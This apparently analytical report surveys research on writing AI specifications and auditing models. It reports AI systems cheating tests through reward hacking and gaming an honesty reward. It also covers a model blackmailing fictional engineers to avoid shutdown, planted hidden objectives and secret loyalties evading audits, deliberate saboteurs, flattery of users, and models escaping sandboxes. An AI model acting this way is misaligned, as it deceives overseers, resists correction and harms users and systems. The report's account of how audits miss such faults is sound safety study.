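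In November 2025 Anthropic reported the same kind of spread from a fault that arises in ordinary training. Its researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating the tests (reward hacking). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept their training.

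The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which Anthropic's researchers added a line to the training prompts that described the cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they didn't go on to misbehave more widely.

Jose and Stastny presume that the text a model is first trained on links cheating on tests with other bad conduct, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens that other conduct. If the prompt permits the cheating, a well-behaved assistant could have given the same answer, so the reward strengthens little besides the cheating. The insecure-code experiment offers some support for this explanation. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, models trained on the same code showed almost no wider misconduct in standard tests.

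A specification writer who didn't know this would write that the assistant must never cheat on a test. That is the right rule for anyone who reads the specification. But if trainers copied it into the prompts of tasks that reward cheating, they would be rewarding the model for breaking an explicit rule, which, under this explanation, should make the wider misbehavior worse.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that honest solutions failed, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They scored each model's misconduct by averaging eight ratings from an automated audit with the results of two scenarios, one tempting the model to blackmail someone and the other to frame a colleague. In five training runs without permission to cheat, the models scored between 0.25 and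 0.36. Models trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by other researchers that found no measurable benefit from the permission, so the effect may depend on the model.

They then took the permission out of the prompt and instead trained the model, before the same reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this idea and defended it under hostile questioning. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, each worse than all five runs without any permission. If the documents had made no difference, all four runs would be worse than the other five by chance only once in 126 times.

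However, when a model was trained on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences, and then learned to cheat, it gave more answers that judged acts this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can link cheating to a new idea but do not easily break a link the model already has.

A specification resembles those documents more than it resembles a line in a training prompt. An author who had heard that permission works might have made the model worse by writing it into a specification that trainers then turned into documents, while one who had never heard of inoculation prompting would have left the matter alone. Trainers can add the permission to their prompts, and the specification can still forbid cheating for its human readers. Jose and Stastny suspect that developers train on much more specification text than they did, so the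 result may not hold at full scale.

### Sentences whose effects nobody can read off the page

The permission can also leave a hidden fault in the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked the model its name in the format of the 90 answers, its answers identified it as Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. This largely removed the problem in nine of ten runs, but only when the later test used no such prompt.

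With the training prompt restored, the model claimed to be Hitler almost every time. It also did so at substantial rates after the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which an author would probably consider the safest sentence. The rates varied greatly between runs, and a different training prompt caused much less of this behavior, so the result shows that this can happen, not that it usually does.

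*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports something similar for an invented marker word meant to isolate bad behavior. Sentences that negated the marker or replaced it with ordinary English synonyms often still brought the behavior back.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that trainers can spot dangerous sentences that lay authors would miss. In tests on small models, the prompts most likely to revive a suppressed behavior were those that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviors, but if it holds for larger models, anyone who wants to know what a sentence will do has to run the model.

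Experienced researchers have also failed to predict the effects of training text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests midtraining, which adds documents between a model's initial training and post-training. Its authors include Wolfe, from the Model Spec project. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well and another on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly, then trained both to reason about mathematics and code.

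On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. On most of the more realistic chat tests, including one of compliance with the Model Spec, they scored about the same. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better. The researchers had a hypothesis but no good explanation. They left out safety training and didn't use the text of the Model Spec, so the experiment gives little evidence about how to word a specification. It does suggest that an author with a background in training would not have foreseen the result.

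### Reasons, examples and rewards

Specification writers may need to know something simpler about training, such as whether to explain a rule or only state it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined a similar temptation. Misconduct across three such scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

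A different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and asked the assistant for advice, matched the best result from the first kind of example with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also behaved better in a broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Giving reasons helps human readers too, so a careful author would do it without knowing anything about training. The gains also did not come from rewording the constitution. In the advice examples, the most valuable step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Misconduct was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Trainers designed the step, and they could apply it to a constitution by any competent author.

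A specification writer could have seen the blackmail in test results, but could hardly have found its cause in the specification and would have needed the trainers to explain it. Kutasov and colleagues think Anthropic's safety training had left a gap, because nearly all of it was ordinary chat, while the blackmail scenarios gave the model tools such as email.

Reasons may also matter less once the model is rewarded for breaking the rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, wrote three constitutions with the same five rules for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. One gave no reasons. Another stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. A third derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests, for example by arguing that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. After training the model on each constitution,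 the researchers rewarded it for breaking the rules, either by answering harmful requests or by cheating on coding tasks.

The reasons made little difference. Models trained on all three constitutions ended up giving harmful answers at similar rates, and the two constitutions tested on cheating also gave similar results. Training on a constitution slowed the spread of harmful answers, but a version without the rule against harm slowed it about as much, so the wording of that rule can't have been the cause. However, on short written tasks unlike the coding ones, the models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same rewards.

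The constitutions also affected how the models justified harmful answers. In 92% of these answers, the models reasoned that the rules did not cover the request, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers after training with the same rewards. Wolfe had described a model that cited OpenAI's policies to justify deceiving users. These results suggest that rewriting a policy won't stop such arguments while training still rewards the behavior.

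Each constitution was tested in only one training run, on one small model. Loyalty to a country is also a strange reason to avoid harm, and a better reason might have lasted longer. Khursheed and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, by Li and colleagues, in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules. That study did not then reward the models for breaking the rules. The two results could both hold if reasons help a model apply a rule but don't keep it following the rule when training rewards breaking it. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

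Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how few contrary examples it takes to make a model stop following a written rule. In an invented world, a model chose which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a seven-clause charter or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

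They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter 13% of the time, though in conversation it knew and endorsed the charter about as much as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and still chose the cheaper crew.

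Baines and colleagues also tested what happens when trainers demonstrate some rules and describe others only in the charter documents. Their later examples covered five of the seven clauses, which models learned fully even without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The researchers caution that companies may use better methods than the public knows about.

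An author can't protect a rule from any of this by rewriting it. But it helps her to know which of her rules the training examples demonstrate and which training tasks reward a model for breaking a rule, and trainers can tell her both in a few lines. If no examples demonstrate a rule, she can ask for some, or avoid promising the public that the model will follow it.

Rewards can also improve a model's behavior. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved OpenAI models' behavior well beyond the subjects they trained on. A specification writer can help choose the traits without knowing how to build the reward.

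### Finding gaps in the text by testing

Many faults in a specification, such as two rules that conflict or a word with two meanings, have nothing to do with training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) presents a way to find such faults on a large scale. Schulman, who had helped start the Model Spec, was a co-author.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values. For example, the request for task adherence and business optimization came from a user who wanted a paragraph for the board promising that a move to the cloud would halve costs, with no caveats. The researchers also made versions in which the user leaned toward one value or the other. After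 removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered a varied subset of about 300,000 requests. For each request, another model described possible answers on a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it), then scored each answer on that scale. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores for whichever of the request's two values divided the models more, and counted 1.5 or above as high.

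If five models score 6, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on task adherence, the standard deviation is about 2.2, because some wrote the one-sided paragraph and others refused or hedged. Scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 give about 0.5, because the models handled the request in much the same way. At least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

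The researchers checked five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec to find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in its text. Three models from different companies judged each answer, and an answer failed if at least two called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests sampled | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
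| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five models try different approaches and all fail, the most likely explanation is that the rules leave no good answer. On the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they largely agreed. A specification writer who read 200 cases would find about two such failures in a random sample and about 19 in a sample of the most divisive requests. She could do this without knowing how the models were trained.

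Reading the cases revealed several kinds of fault:

- **Contradiction.** The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold risky information. A request that might come from a researcher or from someone dangerous could break one rule or the other whatever the model did.
- **Vague terms.** Asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges faulted both for departing from "an objective point of view", which the text didn't define well enough to settle the matter.
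- **Missing detail.** Five models refused to explain how to build a weapon for self-defense. Some suggested safe alternatives and others simply refused, yet all of them passed.

The judges disagreed with one another, too. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. One judge found nothing false in the answer, while another thought that leaving out established science made it inaccurate. An author can learn from such a split that her rule on accuracy doesn't cover omissions. She doesn't need a model trained on her text to run this test, only several careful readers and a set of sample answers.

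The choice of judges changes the numbers. Among the most divisive requests, the share on which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if a complaint from any one judge counts as a failure. The method is therefore more useful for choosing which cases a specification writer should read than for measuring how good the specification is.

The test also doesn't always show whether the rule or the training is at fault. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues considered this a breach of the Model Spec, which told models to present views from across a spectrum of opinion and included a similar example that favored complying. If that reading is right, the text was reasonably clear and the models had learned something else. A specification writer who thinks the refusal is better can change the rule. Otherwise the trainers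 have to change the models, and she needs to ask them how hard that would be.

### What an author needs to know

The best-supported conclusion is that specification writers need to know how the trained model behaves. They can find conflicts and vague terms by reading its answers, and no one has shown a reliable way to predict the effects of a sentence in the specification without running the model. But asking the model about its rules is a poor test of whether it follows them. The model that Jose and Stastny trained on documents gave answers that approved of reward hacking but still misbehaved, and the charter model's answers kept endorsing rules that it mostly ignored. Writers need results from tests in which the model has to act, run after all training is finished.

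Such results can still mislead if the tests look nothing like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The person who designs the tests may therefore need to know what the training data contained, although the specification writer who reads the results does not.

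Authors also need to know which fixes are feasible, mostly so that they can choose between changing a rule and changing the model. The charter experiment suggests that this includes knowing which rules the training examples cover. Trainers can give authors all of this information in writing, but they have to be candid about tasks that reward bad behavior, and an author who knows nothing about training may not think to ask. A standard list of questions would solve most of this problem.

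Detailed knowledge of training matters most for the people who turn a specification into training material, and at OpenAI that is mainly the trainers' job. Anthropic has more reason to want specification writers with that knowledge because it trains its models on its constitution, but even there the largest measured gains came from the examples, documents and rewriting steps that trainers added.

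Expertise in training might still save time. Suppose an author has ten possible wordings for a rule and testing each one takes a separate training run. Someone who could rule out six in advance would save six runs, even if she couldn't say which of the other four was best. A trainer who commented on the draft could save the same six runs, so this is a stronger reason to let trainers review the text than to have them write it.

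None of these experiments compared different specification writers. A developer could ask two groups to draft the same ten rules, one after working alongside trainers and the other with only test results and a trainer's written comments, then train small models on each draft and test them in situations neither group had considered. This would directly measure what writers gain by working with trainers, though results from small models might not hold for large ones.

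## Experiments on evaluators who cannot see how a model was trained

Evaluators probably need training records more than specification writers do, because evaluators have to choose a few thousand situations to test out of an endless number. An information wall would take those records away. Nobody could measure what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost by isolating its commissioners from its own experts, but researchers can plant a fault in an AI model, show the training data to some evaluators and not to others, and compare how many in each group find it.

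### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment they called an auditing game. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue an objective and keep it secret. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

The objective was to please the reward model, which scores an assistant's answers during post-training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted it. They first trained the assistant on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, including recipes with chocolate and answers that don't advise seeing a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the 52 preferences without revealing that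 it was doing so. A team that noticed chocolate in strange places had therefore found only an effect of the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' methods included testing the model's behavior, searching its training data, and using interpretability tools, which examine the numbers inside a model as it works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed.

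This fits the critics' claim that separation deprives evaluators of expertise, but four teams are too few to settle the question. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as inexperience, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the training data. Nobody could repeat the game with the same people, because they now knew the answer. The game also favored teams with the data in a way that real audits may not, because the data included documents that described the fault.

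### AI agents replay the game

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) thought it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results, so in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* they replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start from scratch any number of times. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early guess. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

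Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to winning, but one of those tools, the sparse autoencoder, may have worked mainly as another way to search the data. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, and researchers build one by running a large amount of text through the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents in the 2025 work succeeded when that text included the documents about the Oxford study and failed when it did not.

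In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a newer agent and varied what it could see. They gave some agents a natural language autoencoder, a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. They trained it only on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the tool but without the model's training data found the objective 12% to 15% of the time. Agents with neither found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

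So a better view of the model's internals partly made up for not having the training data. Evaluators who can only converse with a model could not use this method, because the tool starts out as a copy of the model under test. The tool also sometimes invents details, and most agents that used it still failed. Anthropic developed the tool and ran the test itself, on a single model.

Agents that could search only the text from the model's first stage of training did better than agents that could search all of its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents seemed to assume misconduct begins in post-training, so those with post-training data mostly searched there. Agents with only the earlier text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Giving evaluators every record may therefore achieve little if they are wrong about where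 faults come from.

### How much can evaluators learn from the model alone?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested agents that could not see the training data of the models they investigated. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Most of their results came from versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Half the models learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behavior. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

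An agent that could only hold ordinary conversations identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the model under test to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse, and on average they helped only with the models that were easiest to investigate. Skill in questioning a model may therefore matter more than access to its internals, although the agents used some tools badly and a human expert might do better with them.

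The results depended heavily on how a model was trained. Averaged across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that helped agents on the easiest group often made them less successful on the hardest. An evaluator who doesn't know how a model was trained can't tell which tools to trust on it, but could find out from a line or two of the training records.

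Evaluators can sometimes recover part of the training data from the model itself. One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Agents that only talked with it rarely noticed this. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different AI companies. With this tool, agents identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

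According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only query a model detected nothing until the researchers told them whom the model secretly favored. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) concludes that in some audits, an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can make up for the limited access with enough data and computing power, but that deeper access is important in others. The study leaves access to training data for future work.

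### Saboteurs that did not hide

Some faults are obvious enough that evaluators can find them from the model's behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, read its reports and some of the conversations. He correctly identified all five models within the two-hour limit.

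The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including their own statements that they intended sabotage, but that evidence was lost when the agent averaged and summarized thousands of conversations. An executive who saw only the averages would have had no warning about those two, even with no wall between the evaluators and the trainers.

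Bowman also drew on years of Anthropic's general experience, which blocking access to one model's training records would not take away. The result may not apply to subtler faults. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because auditors might have to measure its average performance instead of reading individual conversations.

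### Where records point an evaluator

Training records mainly help an evaluator decide what to test. For example, an evaluator who knew that GPT-4o had been trained on poisoned fish recipes might have asked it about the sea.

Records also help evaluators explain a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the natural language autoencoder and found that the model seemed fixated on the user's first language not being English. This led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Conversations with the model would have revealed the fault, but the researchers needed the training data to confirm its source.

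Evaluators who start from the trainers' records may look only where the trainers looked. Suppose the trainers recorded that they added 5,000 examples of honest criticism to reduce flattery. An evaluator may test thoroughly for flattery but never check whether the model has become needlessly harsh, which the trainers hadn't considered either.

Nobody has tested this directly with trainers' records, but Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave some agents summaries of earlier automated tests. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as other agents, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. They were better at finding models that deferred to users (41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for agents without summaries) but worse at finding models that withheld information to protect animals (37 attempts, compared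 with 60). Overall, the summaries slightly lowered the success rate.

This is more a reason to delay an evaluator's access to the training records than to deny it. If she tests the model and writes down her findings before opening the records, she can follow her own ideas as well as the trainers' leads.

### Measuring whether a builder and a checker fail together

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure shared blind spots. Ghanem writes about software security, where AI models now write programs and also check them for flaws, but the measure applies equally to trainers and evaluators. It compares two numbers:

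- the share of the builder's own faults that the checker misses
- the share of faults the checker misses when somebody else planted them independently of the builder

Dividing the first by the second gives the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means the checker is as good at catching the builder's faults as it is at catching anyone else's. Above 1, the two tend to fail on the same cases, and below 1, the checker is especially good at catching what the builder gets wrong.

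Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 conversations, and its evaluators miss 20% of planted faults. The evaluators should miss about 20 of the 100 violations if their mistakes are independent of the trainers'. If they miss 50, the ratio of actual to expected misses is 2.5.

A ratio above 1 does not prove that the evaluators learned their blind spots from the trainers, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the two groups never spoke, and half of the 1,000 conversations are easy and half are hard. In the easy half, the model breaks the rule 2% of the time and the evaluators miss 5% of the breaches. In the hard half, the model breaks it 18% of the time and the evaluators miss 35%. The model still breaks the rule 100 times, and the evaluators still miss 20% of faults planted evenly across both halves. But they now miss 32 of the model's own breaches instead of 20, a ratio of 1.6.

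Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. An information wall would not prevent such shared mistakes at an AI developer whose trainers and evaluators studied the same subjects and read the same research.

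Ghanem argues that two organizations with separate staff, managers and budgets can still have the same blind spots if both rely on the same AI model. In the 2026 version of Anthropic's game, Claude models audited a Claude model, and another Claude model graded the results. A developer could forbid its evaluators to talk to trainers and still have this source of shared error.

A developer shouldn't simply pick the arrangement with the lowest ratio, however. In this invented comparison, evaluators who see the training records share more blind spots with the trainers but still catch more faults:

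| | Evaluators without training records | Evaluators with training records |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 100 planted faults | 40 | 20 |
| Missed, of 100 faults that training caused | 48 | 36 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The informed evaluators let 36 real faults through, and the uninformed ones let 48 through. The informed evaluators would have missed only 20 if they had caught the trainers' faults as readily as planted ones. A developer would want to know which faults make up the difference of 16.

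The measure also depends on the planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones. If they are too easy, the ratio will wrongly suggest that independent evaluators are not independent. Ghanem suggests that AI models fail together when they build, defend and attack the same software, but presents this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured it across all three jobs. No published study appears to have calculated the ratio for a developer's trainers and evaluators.

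### Which way information should flow

Training a model against a check can teach it to pass the check without following the rule. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, the models confessed far less often but kept their hidden behaviors. A developer therefore has good reason to limit what evaluators share with trainers, especially the exact test questions and how they score the answers. This reason doesn't apply to what trainers share with evaluators, because a model learns nothing when an evaluator reads its training records.

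The Administrative Procedure Act restricts communication in the opposite direction, from investigators to judges. It can safely let everyone see a judge's reasoning, because a company that learns how judges read a rule can usually comply only by changing its conduct. A model can instead learn to recognize the test and comply only then. The risk of private persuasion, which the Act addresses, still exists when trainers want to argue that a failure doesn't matter, but a developer can bar that argument without withholding the records.

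Trainers do need to learn something from the tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to improve scores on public benchmarks of ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults they targeted and largely preserved the models' general abilities. An evaluator might tell trainers that the model overpraises beginners' writing, give them a few examples, and keep several hundred other test questions secret to check whether the repair worked. Each round of results she shared would reveal a little more about the hidden questions, so she would eventually need new ones.

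Developers have often restricted what evaluators can learn about their models, although sharing this information does less harm than letting evaluators' tests reach the people who train the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have limited outside evaluators' access to details of their models and given them extremely short deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would relax some of these limits. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but withholding training records from evaluators doesn't stop a model from learning their tests.

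## Whether separation would slow the correction of bad behavior

Finding a fault is only the start of correcting it, and critics of separation expect the rest to take longer when a second team is involved. How much longer depends on which parts of the work that team touches. Suppose an assistant has begun to flatter its users. Correcting it takes six steps:

| Step | What happens | Effect of a separate compliance team |
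|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees that the assistant flatters people | Shorter, if the team tests for flattery and the trainers don't |
| Diagnose | Staff work out what in the training caused it | Longer, if the team must do this without the training records |
| Decide | Someone rules that the behavior has to change | Longer, if the team must first learn the case or disagrees with the trainers |
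| Change | Trainers retrain the model, edit its instructions or bring back an earlier version | None, since trainers do this either way |
| Test | Someone checks that the fault has gone and nothing else broke | Longer, by the handoff and any wait in a queue |
| Release | Engineers send the corrected model to users | None, once the team has approved it |

Developers don't always take these steps in order. If an earlier version of the model behaved well, a developer can roll back to it before anyone knows what caused the fault, so diagnosis delays only the next update.

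### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) announced the rollback of the GPT‑4o update and attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave dates and explained how the update had passed review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement alone, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback, the assistant's memory and fresher data. OpenAI then tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions and ran safety tests, which dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers also talked to it, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

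The new version generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the designers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but its launch process contained no test for it. Managers chose the measurements over the designers' doubts and launched the new version, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

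The correction then went quickly:

- **Thursday, April 24.** OpenAI began sending the update to users.
- **Friday, April 25.** It finished the rollout and spent the next two days watching how people used the new version.
- **Sunday, April 27.** By now the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which it said reduced much of the harm.
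- **Monday, April 28.** It started the rollback. This took about 24 hours, because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.
- **Friday, May 2.** It published its fuller diagnosis, which it still called an early assessment.

Users had the flattering model for about five days at most. Once OpenAI was sure of the fault, it took hours to make the first change and about a day to restore the old version. Noticing the fault took longer, and longer still if counted from the designers' first doubts, which came before the launch. Diagnosing the cause took longest but did not delay the rollback.

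### Would an independent check have caught it?

The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the designers' doubts. If so, a separate team with the power to stop a launch might have acted on those doubts, whereas the designers could only advise.

A separate compliance team might also have looked at the same measurements and approved the update. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, like the reward signal OpenAI had added in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well on it. Any team that relied on that test would have had the same blind spot as the trainers, whoever it reported to.

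A check that started from the Model Spec would probably have done better, because the document already told models not to flatter. Someone going through it rule by rule would have noticed that no launch test covered flattery. That person could be one of the trainers, but would need the time and the responsibility to cover the whole document. A compliance team is more likely to have both than a trainer with an update to finish.

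The extra check would have delayed the launch a little. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, about one every ten weeks. If testing for sycophancy and arguing about the results had taken three days, that would have added about 4% to the wait between updates. Nobody urgently needed the update, and in the meantime users would have kept the previous version, which OpenAI later restored.

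A separate team could have done more harm on Sunday night by delaying the revised system prompt. The prompt created a new combination of model and instructions, so a rule that the team must approve every change would have covered it. If the team worked only on weekdays, users might have had the flattering model for another ten hours. A rollback is less of a problem because users have already had the older version. One evaluator on call would have removed most of the Sunday delay and could still have been independent of the trainers.

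After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release. These measures may slow launches, but neither requires a separate team.

### What developers held back in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI models under test had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned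 to release. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On August 7, OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, its next model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's own framework for catastrophic risks required this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted its largest training run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September.

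A second pause came that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted computers. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

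One of those flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February. Nobody knew then that the bug was a security hole, so the fix went unreleased for months, until OpenAI reported the bug.

Anthropic held back work too. It trains models by reinforcement learning in environments, each of which consists of a task and the software that scores the model's attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three interruptions:

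- **February.** The company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up caveats to satisfy a reward for honesty. Staff changed the environments and resumed from a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits.
- **April.** Teams were building environments faster than Anthropic could check them. It froze all changes to the environments used for its main models for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for faults, and returned those to use only after repair.
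- **Summer.** After finding that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, it paused its riskier environments for several weeks. It used the time to build software that detects and blocks attempts to escape. At the end of August some environments were still waiting for a person to review them.

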